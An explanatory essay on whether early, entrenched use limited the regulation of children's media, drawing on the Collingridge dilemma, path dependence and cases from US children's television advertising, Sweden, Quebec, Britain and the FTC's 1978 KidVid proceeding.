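# How early habits of use shaped the regulation of children's media, from television advertising to AI chatbots

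## What it means for use to become entrenched, and how to test whether it limits regulation

Laws and agency rules govern what companies may show, sell or offer to children through television, websites, games, social media and, most recently, AI chatbots. These rules have usually come after the media themselves. American advertisers began designing campaigns for children in the 1960s, but Congress passed no law limiting the commercials in children's programmes until 1990, according to EBSCO's reference article *FTC Conducts Hearings on Ads Aimed at Children*. On the commercial web, the same sequence took only a few years. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, surveyed 212 children's websites and testified to Congress in July 1998 that 89% collected personal information from children and 1% obtained a parent's permission first. By September the FTC was telling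 Congress that the industry's own privacy schemes did not protect children adequately and that a law should back them up. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) that October.

Social media then spread among children below the services' usual minimum age of 13. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reported in a release carried by Medianet (2025) that 80% of the country's 8- to 12-year-olds, an estimated 1.3 million children, used social media in 2024, just over half of them through a parent's or carer's account. CADE's *Children in Australia face growing online risks, new report finds* reported that use was close to universal among Australians aged 10 to 15 before a national minimum age of 16 took effect in December 2025.

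In each case, before the legislature acted, children were already using the medium and companies had built practices around them. Those habits may have prevented governments from adopting rules that were possible at the start. But the same rules might have failed at any date, because legislators disliked regulation, the evidence of harm was thin, or nobody could draft a workable text. Telling these explanations apart requires a clear idea of what becomes harder to change as use spreads. Use is *entrenched* when it is so widespread, and so built into habits, friendships, businesses or law, that it is much harder to change than it would have been at the start.

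### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard statement of the problem comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology policy. He reasoned that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that the harms exist or are coming, and they must be able to change the technology. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains the argument with Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time the harms were clear, change had become slow and expensive. Regulators therefore have the power to change a technology before they know its harms, and much less power once they do. This dilemma still frames debates about when to regulate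 AI, as in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance.

Collingridge argued that established technologies are hard to change because other technologies grow up around them and must change too. His cases included nuclear power stations, high-rise buildings and large irrigation schemes. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the features that made such projects inflexible in his account, among them long lead times, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Children's media have little of this. A broadcaster can drop a commercial within a week, and a platform can quickly redesign its sign-up page. If children's media become hard to change, the reason must lie mostly with people. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, identifies the constituencies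 that form around a technology and have an interest in its continuing. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) adds the users, who grow accustomed to a technology and build social practices on it.

Societies have managed to control entrenched technologies, although the dilemma, taken strictly, implies that no society can control a technology at any point in its life. The *UCLA Law Review* article gives the example of American coal-fired power, a deeply entrenched technology. Estimated yearly deaths from the respiratory illness it causes fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as the government tightened controls. The article's explanation is that a new technology often carries an old kind of risk. Regulators who already know how soot harms the lungs don't need to wait to see the effects of each new furnace. In such cases, advocates of control tend to lose at first and win later, because the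 case for acting becomes easier to make as the activity grows.

This reassurance applies only partly to children's media. Some of the risks were familiar, because contract law had long protected minors from their own bad bargains, and a commercial aimed at a five-year-old raises a similar worry. But the same article puts smartphones and social media, with their effects on adolescents' social and sexual behaviour, among the harder cases. In these cases the risk depends on how people use the product, so a regulator has to watch many scattered users, and the rules affect personal liberty. The article's comparison with attempts to control firearms in the United States is discouraging.

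Croy objects to the claim of early ignorance. He argues that most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. Nobody could foresee the consequences of the car in 1908, but people in 1990 could forecast those of the electric car fairly well because they had lived with the petrol car. Legislators can likewise learn from earlier media. Those considering websites in 1998 could draw on thirty years of argument about television, and those considering chatbots can draw on the arguments about both television and websites.

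Croy also doubts Collingridge's remedy, which was to prefer decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to undo. Keeping a technology correctable costs money, and if the future is as hard to predict as Collingridge supposed, nobody can tell early on how much is worth spending. This objection seems right against the advice to keep everything correctable, but it is weaker against the modest version Croy accepts, that some of the options under development should always be correctable.

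The dilemma is also hard to apply because its terms are loose. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, observe that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. Without dates or thresholds, a defender of the dilemma can always say that a failed rule came too late and a successful one came early enough.

### Path dependence

Economists describe the persistence of early choices more exactly, as path dependence. Puffert's *Path Dependence* defines this as the dependence of economic outcomes on the path of previous outcomes, and not only on present conditions. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of his typewriter over several years so that the type bars would jam less often. At the start of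 the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 such machines in the United States, and rival designs without the jamming problem were coming onto the market. Then touch typing arrived, and its teachers taught it on Sholes's layout. Offices bought the machines that typists knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. By the mid-1890s the industry had settled on QWERTY, just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

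Makers could switch keyboard layouts cheaply, but typists would have had to retrain. So it paid, David writes, "to adapt machines to the habits of men". For children's media, the useful point is that the obstacle to change was a learned habit, and makers adapted the equipment to it.

The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled this mechanism, and Puffert illustrates the model with simple numbers. Two techniques, A and B, compete for two kinds of adopter. Those who lean towards A initially get a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, and those who lean towards B get the reverse. Every ten previous adoptions of a technique add 1 to its payoff for everybody. Adopters arrive in random order, so at first the shares drift. Once A leads by more than 20 adoptions, the extra payoff from its lead outweighs the two-point difference in taste, and even people who lean towards B choose A. The market has then locked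 in to A because of the order in which adopters happened to arrive.

In a variant, everyone has the same tastes. A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 1 for every ten adoptions, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3. Past 30 adoptions, B would be better for everyone. But each newcomer would get at least 10 from A and only 4 from B, so everyone picks A and B's payoff never rises.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that people can see ahead and coordinate. The owner of technique B could sell it below cost to the first adopters and recover the money later. They also disputed the keyboard example, citing ergonomic studies that found an advantage of only two to six per cent for the rival Dvorak layout, too little to justify retraining. Puffert, who thinks path dependence is real and important, concedes that this claim about retraining appears to stand. The same caution applies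 to regulation. People may keep a habit because changing it isn't worth the trouble, so a lasting practice does not show that something better was available and blocked. Nor does the absence of a rule show that earlier habits prevented it.

A government can coordinate a change that individuals cannot make alone, so a law may end a habit that no single user can abandon. Law can also prolong such a habit, and Puffert's case of British coal wagons shows both effects. Small, antiquated wagons stayed on the railways until the middle of the twentieth century, although modern ones would have cut operating costs by about 56%. One reason was regulation, which obliged the railways to carry the old wagons at set rates or compensate their owners. The government's nationalisation of the railways and the mines after the Second World War soon ended their use.

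### Three ways an option can narrow

A *regulatory option* is a rule that a government could lawfully adopt, find the votes for and enforce. The option narrows when any of these becomes harder. The *UCLA Law Review* article similarly divides the capacity to control a risk into legal authority, political support, and the technical and administrative means to act.

An option becomes unlawful when a court strikes down that kind of rule or a legislature withdraws the power to make it. It becomes politically impossible when the people who would have to vote for it expect to lose more than they gain, perhaps because an industry now depends on the revenue or parents have come to rely on the service. Loss of enforceability, the last kind of narrowing, is the easiest to miss because the rule may remain law. Judging it requires separating *compliance*, whether a company meets its legal duty, from *adherence*,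 whether a child stays off a restricted service, since either can fail without the other.

Australian evidence on children under 13 shows how established use can weaken enforcement. Of the 8- to 12-year-olds who had used social media, 36% had their own accounts, and 77% of that group had help setting them up, mostly from parents or carers. Most of the services that eSafety questioned relied solely on a birthdate that the user typed in. According to eSafety's *Children and social media*, only 13% of the children with accounts had lost one in 2024 for being under age. An age limit is weak when parents help their children get around it. Before Australia passed its minimum-age law, the eSafety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, warned that restrictions on use would be difficult to implement. Capital Brief's *Labor seeks to pressure platforms* linked her warning to the number of children already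 using social media.

One kind of narrowing can turn into another. In 1980, after heavy lobbying, Congress barred the FTC from basing a children's advertising rule on unfairness, which made a political defeat into a legal limit. The distinction still matters because each kind needs a different remedy. A new statute can restore a lost power, but it does not fix an age check that relies on a typed-in birthdate.

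### The test

To find out whether entrenched use narrowed an option in a given case, one has to ask:

1. What rules did people propose before the use spread, and what rules did they propose afterwards?
2. Which rules did a government adopt, and in what form?
3. Could something other than entrenched use explain the difference?

A rule counts as early if it comes before most children in the relevant age group use the medium and before companies depend on those children for revenue. This is a rough threshold, but Collingridge did not give one.

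The hardest part of the test is ruling out other explanations. The main ones are ideology, weak evidence of harm, poor drafting and weak enforcement, and there are real examples of each. In 1970 a Boston group, Action for Children's Television, petitioned the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, to end commercials in children's programmes. Four years later the FCC declined to require any specific change, citing as a major reason the lack of clear research on how advertising affected children. In 1984 it removed all its limits on commercial time on the ground that the market would set better ones, a fairly clear case of ideology. Westen (2006), in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*, primarily blames politics for the end of the FTC's 1978 attempt to restrict children's advertising, but he also describes problems of definition and proof that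 his staff never solved. Because Westen ran that rulemaking, his admission about the drafting deserves more weight than his complaint about the politics. Where platforms barely try to find under-age users, poor enforcement is little evidence of whether enforcement is possible.

The case that entrenched use limited regulation is strongest where a rule had support early and lost it later, and nothing else important changed in between. It gains some support if opponents cited existing users or revenue, or if the rule that finally passed made exceptions for them. It weakens if the same proposal had already failed when few children used the medium, or if a strict rule passed when nearly all of them did. Australia's minimum age law for social media passed despite near-universal use, so any limiting effect there would have to appear in enforcement.

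The main difficulty is that there are few matched cases, in which similar governments regulated the same medium, one early and one late. The dilemma would lead us to expect this, since people seldom propose rules for a medium that hardly anyone uses yet. Researchers therefore have to compare countries with different constitutions, or decades with different politics. Evidence of harm also tends to accumulate as use spreads, so a late rule may benefit from better evidence while it faces stronger habits, and the record shows only the net result.

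Reversals within one country help a little in testing whether entrenched use limits regulation. American broadcasters depended on children's advertising both in 1984, when the FCC abolished its limits, and in 1990, when Congress told the FCC to bring limits back, so entrenched revenue cannot explain both decisions. It might explain why the new rule limited commercials rather than banning them. Activists had asked for a ban in 1970, but the FCC's 1992 limits allowed 10.5 minutes of commercials an hour on weekends and 12 on weekdays.

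### Timeline

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1970 | Action for Children's Television petitions the FCC |
| 1974 | The FCC declines to adopt the group's proposals |
| 1978 | The FTC proposes restrictions on television advertising to children |
| 1981 | The FTC ends the proceeding without a rule |
| 1984 | The FCC removes its limits on commercial time |
| 1990 | Congress passes the Children's Television Act |
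| 1992 | New FCC limits on commercial time begin |
| 1998 | Congress passes COPPA |
| 2000 | COPPA takes effect |
| 2006 | Facebook opens to anyone aged 13 or over |
| 2011 | South Korea's night-time gaming curfew begins |
| 2019 | China limits minors' gaming hours |
| 2021 | China tightens its limits; South Korea's legislature votes to end its curfew |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2024 | Australia passes its minimum-age law for social media |
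| 2025 | Australia's law takes effect; California passes a law on companion chatbots |

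## How children's television came to depend on advertising

Commercial broadcasters in the United States show their programmes for free and make money by selling advertising time. They have funded children's programmes this way since the 1960s, so proposals to remove the commercials have tended to sound like threats to the programmes.

Advertisers pay more for a minute of airtime when more children are watching, so broadcasters choose and schedule programmes to draw the largest child audience at the lowest cost. Producers set their budgets by what the commercials will earn. After some years nobody maintains another source of funding, and a ban on commercials removes the income without reducing the costs.

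A ban on commercials is much harsher than a limit. Suppose an hour of cartoons costs a station $10,000, and the station sells 12 minutes of commercials in it at $1,000 each, making a profit of $2,000. If a rule limits commercials to 10 minutes, the station breaks even, and it may still make a profit if advertisers competing for fewer minutes pay more for each. If a rule bans them, the station loses $10,000 every time it shows the cartoons. It would do better with a talk show for adults, which can still carry commercials.

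Advertising also affected what sort of programmes broadcasters made. Action for Children's Television (ACT), the Boston group that petitioned the FCC in 1970, argued in a brief that broadcasters had a financial reason to attract every child from 2 to 12 with the same show, because the audience for children's programmes was already small. ACT said that the cheapest way to do this was with loud, fast, crude and violent programmes, and that educational programmes for a particular age cost more and drew fewer viewers. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted the brief in *Action for Children's Television v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977).

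### The 1970 petition and the FCC's refusal

ACT asked the FCC for three rules. The first would ban sponsors and commercials from children's programmes. The second would bar performers on those programmes from mentioning products, services or shops by brand name. The third would require every station to carry at least 14 hours of children's programmes a week, with separate programmes for ages 2 to 5, 6 to 9 and 10 to 12. This minimum would have stopped stations from responding to the ban on commercials by dropping children's programmes.

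The FCC's *Notice of Inquiry and Notice of Proposed Rule Making* (1971) counted over 2,000 letters and short memoranda from the public supporting ACT and about 20 letters against, which mostly argued that parents should control what their children watched. Most of the formal pleadings, which came from networks, station owners, toy makers, confectioners and advertising agencies, among others, opposed the proposed rules. The objectors argued that the rules would violate the First Amendment, that children's programmes were too hard to define, and that a ban would be self-defeating because it would cut off the programmes' funding. They also predicted severe effects on financially marginal stations.

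The FCC then asked for more data without proposing any rule of its own, a delay that Commissioner Nicholas Johnson called "Kafkaesque". By 1974 it had received more than 100,000 comments, which filled 63 volumes.

Meanwhile the industry tried to head off regulation. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) ran a voluntary code that about 60% of commercial stations subscribed to. In 1972 the code's administrators voted to cut non-programme material in children's shows from 16 minutes an hour to 12. In June 1974, after NAB officials met privately with the FCC's chairman, Richard Wiley, the association tightened the code further, to allow 10 minutes an hour at weekends and 14 on weekdays from January 1975, and 9.5 and 12 from January 1976. The chronology in *Food Advertising and Marketing Directed at Children and Adolescents in the US* lists the 1976 figures as FCC limits, but the court's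 account shows that the industry wrote them and the FCC endorsed them.

In October 1974 the FCC published its policy statement and declined to adopt ACT's rules, partly because the research was thin. It accepted that very young children could not tell a programme from a commercial, but rejected the proposed ban on financial grounds. "Advertising is the basis for the commercial broadcasting system," it wrote, and it argued that without that income stations would inevitably cut back on children's programmes. It thought it unrealistic to expect stations to improve these programmes while taking away a major source of their funding.

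The argument was plausible, but the FCC did not estimate in that passage how many programmes would be lost, and no one had tested a full ban. The only evidence came from partial cuts, and it was mildly reassuring, because Saturday-morning cartoons stayed on the air after the industry reduced its own commercial time.

In the same statement, the FCC also said that it saw no need to set a minimum number of hours for children's programmes, because the market would continue to supply them. It wrote that if it had banned the commercials, such rules "would, in all probability, have been necessary". So the commissioners knew that a ban could work if they combined it with a quota, as ACT had proposed. They were unwilling to adopt a quota, partly because they considered detailed supervision of programmes a sensitive matter under the First Amendment.

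ACT asked the FCC to reconsider and reduced its demands. It now wanted 12 hours of children's programmes a week, a ban on commercials only in and around programmes for pre-school children, and encouragement for the networks to cooperate by taking turns producing good children's programmes. The FCC refused all three, and ACT went to court.

In 1977 the appeals court upheld the FCC's decision to let the industry try regulating itself. But Judge Edward Tamm wrote in the court's opinion that the FCC might well have adequate authority to regulate in this area, perhaps even enough to impose the ban ACT had proposed seven years earlier.

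### Deregulation and the toy shows

Self-regulation lasted less than a decade. The Justice Department brought an antitrust case against the NAB code's advertising rules, and the association abandoned the code after a court ruled against it in 1982, which left only the FCC's guidelines.

Charren, ACT's president, was by then telling the commissioners that the market was failing children. According to Education Week (1982), she said that stations in 26 of the country's 50 largest television markets had cancelled CBS's long-running morning show *Captain Kangaroo*, and that those in Phoenix and San Francisco were showing it at 5:30 and 6:00 in the morning. CBS could sell commercials in the programme, but that alone did not keep an educational show on the air at an hour when children were awake.

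In January 1984, however, the FCC found that the video market as a whole was not clearly failing to serve children, and that fixed programming requirements would raise serious legal and policy problems, according to a 1985 appeal ruling on Justia. Later in 1984 it repealed its guidelines on commercial time and left the amount of advertising to the market, as the law-journal article *Children's Television Act of 1990* describes.

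The FCC also dropped its restriction on programme-length commercials, shows so interwoven with a sales message that the whole show counts as advertising. Only months before, ACT had tried to have the restriction enforced through a complaint against ABC's *Pac-Man*, CBS's *Dungeons and Dragons* and NBC's *Smurfs* (Currence, 1983, *TV Shows Are Full-Length Ads, Group Alleges*).

After deregulation, the number of toy-based children's shows rose from 13 to more than 70, and revenue from the related products tripled, according to Common Sense Media's *Menudo, Mary Lou Retton, and "Schoolhouse Rock"* (2018). The group campaigns for stronger children's media rules and cited these figures while arguing against a proposal to relax them. It also says the type of programme changed. ABC introduced *Schoolhouse Rock*, a series of short educational songs, in 1973, when the FCC was pressuring the networks,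 and replaced it in 1985 with music videos by the band Menudo.

Shows based on toys deepened the dependence on advertising. Toy companies had previously bought minutes in a broadcaster's programme. Now they could bring the programme itself to market, as Mattel's syndication company did with *Captain Power and the Soldiers of the Future*, and the whole half-hour displayed the product. A limit on commercial minutes does little about a show whose characters are sold as toys. Freda Thyden, an FCC official, defended the arrangement in the *Multinational Monitor* (1987), arguing that any line between a show based on a toy and a toy based on a show was too arbitrary. Such a rule would be hard to draft, since a successful cartoon often leads to toys anyway. She also suggested that parents should act as small-scale regulators, but this did not justify the FCC's decision to drop its limits on ordinary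 commercials, which were easy to count.

In 1987 the D.C. Circuit sent the deregulation back to the FCC. Judge Kenneth Starr wrote for a unanimous panel that the FCC had failed to consider children's special needs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FCC Told to Review Rules on Children's TV Shows*.

### The Children's Television Act and the three-hour rule

The FCC had not yet restored its advertising limits when Congress passed a bill in 1988, which President Reagan vetoed on free-speech grounds. Congress tried again the following year. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce (1989) heard evidence in April on a bill to bring back the limits and enforce broadcasters' duty to educate children. The Children's Television Act became law in October 1990 and required the FCC to finish its rules within 180 days. The new limits took effect in 1992.

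| From | Who set the limit | Weekend minutes per hour | Weekday minutes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1975 | NAB code | 10 | 14 |
| January 1976 | NAB code | 9.5 | 12 |
| 1984 | FCC removes its guidelines | No limit | No limit |
| 1992 | Children's Television Act | 10.5 | 12 |

The Act's weekend limit was looser than the one the industry had set for itself in 1974. It was also looser in what it counted, because it covered only commercial matter, while the NAB code had covered all non-programme material. After twenty years of campaigning, ACT had won a weaker version of a limit that most broadcasters had once accepted voluntarily, but the new limit had the force of law and applied to cable operators and every commercial station. ACT disbanded once the Act had passed (Curran and Richards, 2000, *The Regulation of Children's Advertising in the US*).

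The FCC also restored a policy against programme-length commercials, but the term now applied to a programme tied to a product only if commercials for that product ran during the programme. A station could therefore show a cartoon about a line of toys as long as it advertised those toys at another time. This is the clearest American example of a rule that accommodated an established business. In 1983 the FCC still had a policy that ACT could invoke against the toy shows themselves. By 1991 there were dozens more such shows, and the new policy allowed them.

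The Act also required the FCC, when renewing a station's licence, to consider whether the station had served children's educational needs, but it set no number of hours. The FCC proposed stricter rules in 1995 and adopted them 4 to 0 in August 1996. Kidscreen's *FCC agrees to three-hour rule* (1996) reported that broadcasters, campaigners, producers and President Clinton had worked out the guidelines at a White House meeting ten days earlier.

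FCC staff could approve the children's part of a station's licence renewal if the station broadcast at least three hours a week of "core" educational programmes. A station that fell short had to demonstrate an equivalent commitment or take its case to the commissioners. A core programme had to have education as a significant purpose, run for at least 30 minutes, air in a regular weekly slot and start no earlier than 7 a.m. In January 2001 the FCC reported in its *Three-Year Review of Broadcaster Implementation of the Children's Television Rules* that commercial stations were complying.

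The three-hour quota was a little over a fifth of the 14 hours that ACT had asked for. Still, it was the type of rule that the FCC had declined to make in 1974, when it said that a ban on commercials would require one. The FCC now adopted the quota without banning commercials.

In July 2019 the FCC voted 3 to 2 to relax the rule. The FCC said in its order (Federal Register, 2019) that children now had educational programmes on cable and online and watched far less live broadcast television, although children in poorer and minority households were more likely to depend on it. Stations must now show 156 hours of core programmes a year, which still averages three hours a week. Up to 52 of those hours need not run in a regular weekly slot, and core programmes can air from 6 a.m. Stations may also show some of the hours on a secondary digital channel. Pillsbury's *Annual Children's Television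 Programming Report Filing Due for 2025*, a law firm's guide, describes these options in detail.

The limits on commercials were still in force, unchanged, in 2026. Stations had to certify their compliance for the previous year by 30 January, according to the law firm Lerman Senter's *KidVid Reports and Commercial Limits Certifications Due by January 30, 2026*. The year's public dispute about children's television concerned programme ratings rather than commercials. In April the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, asked whether ratings should flag gender-identity themes, according to the Washington Examiner's *FCC eyes TV ratings for transgender content in children's programs* (2026), and he was still arguing with House Democrats about it in September.

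### Sweden

Advertisers in the United States were already paying for children's programmes when ACT was founded, so the American case cannot show what would have happened if the rules had come first. Sweden comes closer to a case in which they did. Its public broadcaster, SVT, was funded by a licence fee and carried no commercials. When parliament opened a terrestrial channel to advertising in 1991, it banned commercials designed to catch the attention of children under 12, and any commercials immediately before, during or after children's programmes.

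The ban cost Swedish broadcasters no income, since none of them had been selling such commercials. It also did not threaten the main source of children's programmes, because SVT went on making them with public money. This is about as favourable to early action as a test of the Collingridge dilemma can be. Legislators did not need to wait for Swedish evidence of harm, because they could look at decades of commercial television abroad.

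Even so, the ban did not keep television advertising from reaching Swedish children. TV3, a channel aimed at Scandinavian viewers, had been broadcasting by satellite from London since the end of 1987, under British rules that permitted advertising to children. In 1997 the European Court of Justice ruled, in a case about commercials for a children's magazine published by De Agostini, that Sweden could not apply its ban to broadcasts from other member states. Sweden later pressed for a ban across the European Union but failed to get one. By acting early, it had avoided a fight with its own broadcasters over lost revenue, but it could not control channels based elsewhere.

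Sweden is also a poor place to measure how its advertising ban affected what children eat or ask for. Children with satellite or cable still saw commercials, and there was no earlier period of domestic advertising for comparison.

### Quebec

Quebec banned advertising to children after the practice had become normal. Its Consumer Protection Act of 1978 prohibited commercial advertising directed at people under 13, and the ban took effect in April 1980. According to the Ontario Public Health Association's *Marketing to Children Ban Lessons Learned from Quebec's Experience* (2013), officials decide whether an advertisement is directed at children by considering the product's nature and purpose and how, when and where the advertisement presents it. A toy commercial can therefore be lawful if it addresses parents at an hour when few children are watching.

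Irwin Toy, a Canadian toy company that advertised on television, challenged Quebec's ban on advertising to children under 13 in a case that lasted nine years. In *Irwin Toy v. Quebec* (1989), the Supreme Court of Canada held that advertising was protected expression but upheld the ban by three votes to two. The majority relied partly on research that FTC staff had gathered for an abandoned rule on children's advertising. The research indicated that young children do not understand that commercials are meant to persuade them. The majority accepted that legislators could reasonably set the age limit at 13, although the evidence was strongest for younger children.

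The majority also thought the companies' real concern was the effect on their revenue, and answered that they would have to find new ways to market children's products. They could still advertise to parents. Protecting children therefore far outweighed an established business's losses, at least in a constitutional system that lets governments justify reasonable limits on speech.

The evidence on consumption is better for Quebec than for Sweden, because Quebec's ban affected some families much more than others. English-speaking children in Quebec could watch American and Ontario channels, which still carried the commercials. French-speaking children mostly watched Quebec's own channels. Marvin Goldberg used this difference in a 1990 comparison of children in Montreal and found that the French-speaking children had fewer sugary children's cereals at home. But families who speak different languages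 may also eat differently, so a simple comparison cannot isolate the ban's effect.

In a 2011 study of fast food, the economists Tirtha Dhar and Kathy Baylis tried to separate the effect of Quebec's advertising ban from other differences between households. Using Canadian household spending surveys from 1984 to 1992, they combined three comparisons: households with children and those without, French-speaking and English-speaking households, and Quebec and Ontario, which had no ban. If French-speaking families simply like fast food less, that preference should also appear among French speakers without children and those in Ontario, so subtracting those differences removes it. The remaining reduction is specific to French-speaking households with children in Quebec, the group most exposed to the ban.

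Dhar and Baylis found that these households were 13% less likely to buy fast food in a given week. The ban did not appear to lower how much they spent in the weeks when they did buy it. Dhar and Baylis estimated the total reduction in spending at US$88 million a year. Global News' *Ad bans lead to less fast food eating in Quebec, study says* reported the result as evidence for the ban.

The design is strong, but the surveys start four years after the ban took effect, so they do not show purchases falling when the commercials stopped. The estimate also depends on the assumption that nothing else, such as the location of restaurants, set French-speaking families with children in Quebec apart. The Montreal Economic Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *Restricting the advertising of a product in order to reduce consumption* (2011) that such restrictions do not typically reduce consumption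 of established products. Quebec's results are evidence against that claim for fast food, but they come from a place where two groups of neighbours watched different channels, and a ban would have less effect where everybody could watch commercials from across the border.

The evidence about programme funding is weaker, because some children's television in Quebec already had public funding. The ministry of education had paid for *Passe-Partout*, a popular pre-school series, since 1977, and the national public broadcaster had dropped commercials from its children's programmes in the mid-1970s. After 1980, private channels had less reason to make children's programmes, as the FCC had predicted for American stations. The ban did not end children's television in Quebec. Quebec's experience shows that a ban can survive where public money pays for a good part of the programmes, but it is little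 guide to what would happen in a country without that funding.

### Britain

Britain phased in restrictions on advertising food and drink high in fat, salt or sugar. From April 2007 the broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, barred these commercials in and around programmes that were made for children or appealed particularly to children aged 4 to 9. In January 2008 it extended the rule to programmes appealing to children up to 15. Dedicated children's channels, which depended most on the income, had until January 2009 to remove the last of these commercials.

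Ofcom had considered banning all such commercials before 9 p.m. but rejected the idea because it judged the loss to broadcasters disproportionate. The FCC's reasoning in 1974 was similar, but Ofcom, unlike the FCC, estimated the cost of each option and used the estimates to choose a rule.

The narrower rule reduced the number of commercials for unhealthy food that children saw. Ofcom's final review in 2010 found a 37% fall between 2005 and 2009, and a larger one among children aged 4 to 9 than among older children. But the rule mostly did not cover early-evening family programmes, which many children watch. In a 2012 study, Jean Adams and colleagues compared a week of television in one British region before the change with a week after it, and found that unhealthy food made up no smaller a share of the advertising that children saw.

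British budgets for children's programmes fell, but the restrictions on food advertising probably do not explain most of the fall. ITV, the largest commercial broadcaster, closed its children's production unit in 2006, before the restrictions began. It was losing young viewers to specialist channels, and a 2003 law had removed the power of the regulator, Ofcom, to hold it to a quota of children's programmes. Expected losses from the restrictions may have encouraged ITV to close the unit, but its other reasons were probably stronger. Parliament gave Ofcom power over children's programming again in 2017, and between 2019 and 2022 the government ran a fund of up to £57 million for new programmes for young audiences.

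The rule that Ofcom had rejected in 2006 came into force on 5 January 2026. Television channels may no longer show advertisements for less healthy food between 5:30 a.m. and 9 p.m., and companies may not pay to advertise it online at any hour. Parliament approved the measure in 2022 and planned for it to start in 2023, but successive governments postponed it. The final version exempts companies with fewer than 250 employees and brand advertising that does not show an identifiable product.

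### Whether dependence removed the option

Quebec and Britain both restricted advertising that broadcasters already relied on, so such rules are possible despite that dependence. But the dependence makes them harder to establish. Quebec drew on public money and spent nine years in court. Britain took almost two decades to adopt the rule it had first considered, and it accepted exemptions.

In the United States, the trade-off included a quota that the FCC was unwilling to impose in 1974. A majority of commissioners never supported ACT's proposed ban, so Americans never had an easy early chance to adopt it that they later lost. The argument that dependence on advertising narrowed the options therefore rests on the reasons officials gave and the form of the eventual rules. The FCC cited lost funding when it refused the ban, and in 1990 Congress chose a limit that broadcasters had already shown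 they could operate under.

The FCC could still tighten the limits. Since January 1993, the Act has allowed it to change them after public comment and a showing of need, according to PolicyRisk's *Standards for Children's Television Programming*. Children watch much less live television now than in 1974, so a stricter limit would probably cost broadcasters less. It would also protect fewer children, because the Act's limits do not cover online video.

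An outright ban on advertising would still require another source of money for children's television, and the main American alternative, public funding, is shrinking. Public television has come to make much of the country's educational programming, and the FCC noted in a 2019 order that a round-the-clock PBS Kids channel reached more than 95% of homes with a television. Congress withdrew federal funding from the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in 2025. In June 2026 it was considering a proposal to give no money to Ready to Learn, the federal programme that pays for educational children's television (Butts, 2026, *Congress Proposes Zero Funding for Local Public Broadcasters' Educational Programming*).

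## How organised opposition stopped the 1978 plan to ban advertising to young children

While the FCC was leaving broadcasters to limit their own commercials, campaigners turned to the FTC, which can act against advertisers for unfair or deceptive practices. Action for Children's Television, Consumers Union and the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a nutrition campaign group, petitioned it to restrict television advertising to children. Donald Kennedy, head of the Food and Drug Administration, wrote in support in December 1977 because he was worried about children's teeth. In April 1978 the FTC opened a rulemaking proceeding, soon nicknamed KidVid, and closed it three and a half years later without adopting a rule.

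The FTC could hardly have proposed the rule much earlier, because its power to do so was new. *Three Rules and a Constitution*, by MacLeod, Brunins and Kertesz, traces that power to a 1964 rule on cigarette warnings, in which the FTC said it would judge whether a practice was unfair by asking whether it offended public policy, whether it was immoral, oppressive or unscrupulous, and whether it substantially injured consumers. The Supreme Court endorsed these criteria in 1972, and in 1975 Congress confirmed that the FTC could write rules for whole industries. By then advertisers had been selling to children on television for more than a decade, so there is no earlier version of KidVid for comparison.

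### The proposal

The FTC asked for comments on three remedies:

1. A ban on all television advertising, for any product, to audiences with a significant share of children too young to understand what a commercial is for. The staff put this age at under 8.
2. A ban on advertising the foods most likely to rot teeth to audiences with a significant share of 8- to 11-year-olds.
3. A requirement that companies advertising other sugared foods to those older children also pay for nutritional or health messages.

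The legal argument for the first remedy was that a commercial deceives children who do not know they are being sold something, even if its claims are true. Westen, who ran the proceeding, recalls that children aged 2 to 11 were watching about 25 hours of television a week and seeing at least 20,000 commercials a year, or about 55 a day, with some 7,000 of the yearly total for sugared products. Psychologists told the staff that children of 3 to 5 believed the characters were real and lived inside the set. Somewhat older children said they could tell a commercial from a programme, but when researchers pressed them, they said the difference was that the commercial was funnier.

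The public comments ran to more than 60,000 pages, a stack 25 to 30 feet high, and hearings in San Francisco and Washington added 6,000 pages of transcript.

### The coalition against it

The first remedy threatened the toy, cereal and candy companies that advertised to children, and the broadcasters who sold them airtime. The second also threatened the cereal and candy companies, as well as sugar producers. Farmers joined the opposition because their wheat went into the sugared cereals.

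The cigarette companies joined too, although Congress had already banned their commercials from the air. Westen says they were convinced that they would be next. Their fear of a precedent had little to do with children's viewing habits, and would have been just as strong if children's television had been new.

The opponents raised $16 million, about a quarter of the FTC's budget, according to the FTC's chairman, Michael Pertschuk, who was on the losing side and attributed the figure to a report in the Washington Star. His lecture *Stoning the National Nanny* (Pertschuk, 1981) describes how they organised. Tom Boggs, a Washington lawyer, coordinated them and once mentioned that he was about to meet representatives of 32 companies and associations. Boggs was also a leading fundraiser for the Democrats' Senate campaign committee, whose chairman, Wendell Ford, led the Senate subcommittee that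 oversaw the FTC. Pertschuk's team for dealing with Congress was small and included an intern, and the law forbade the agency to spend public money on lobbying.

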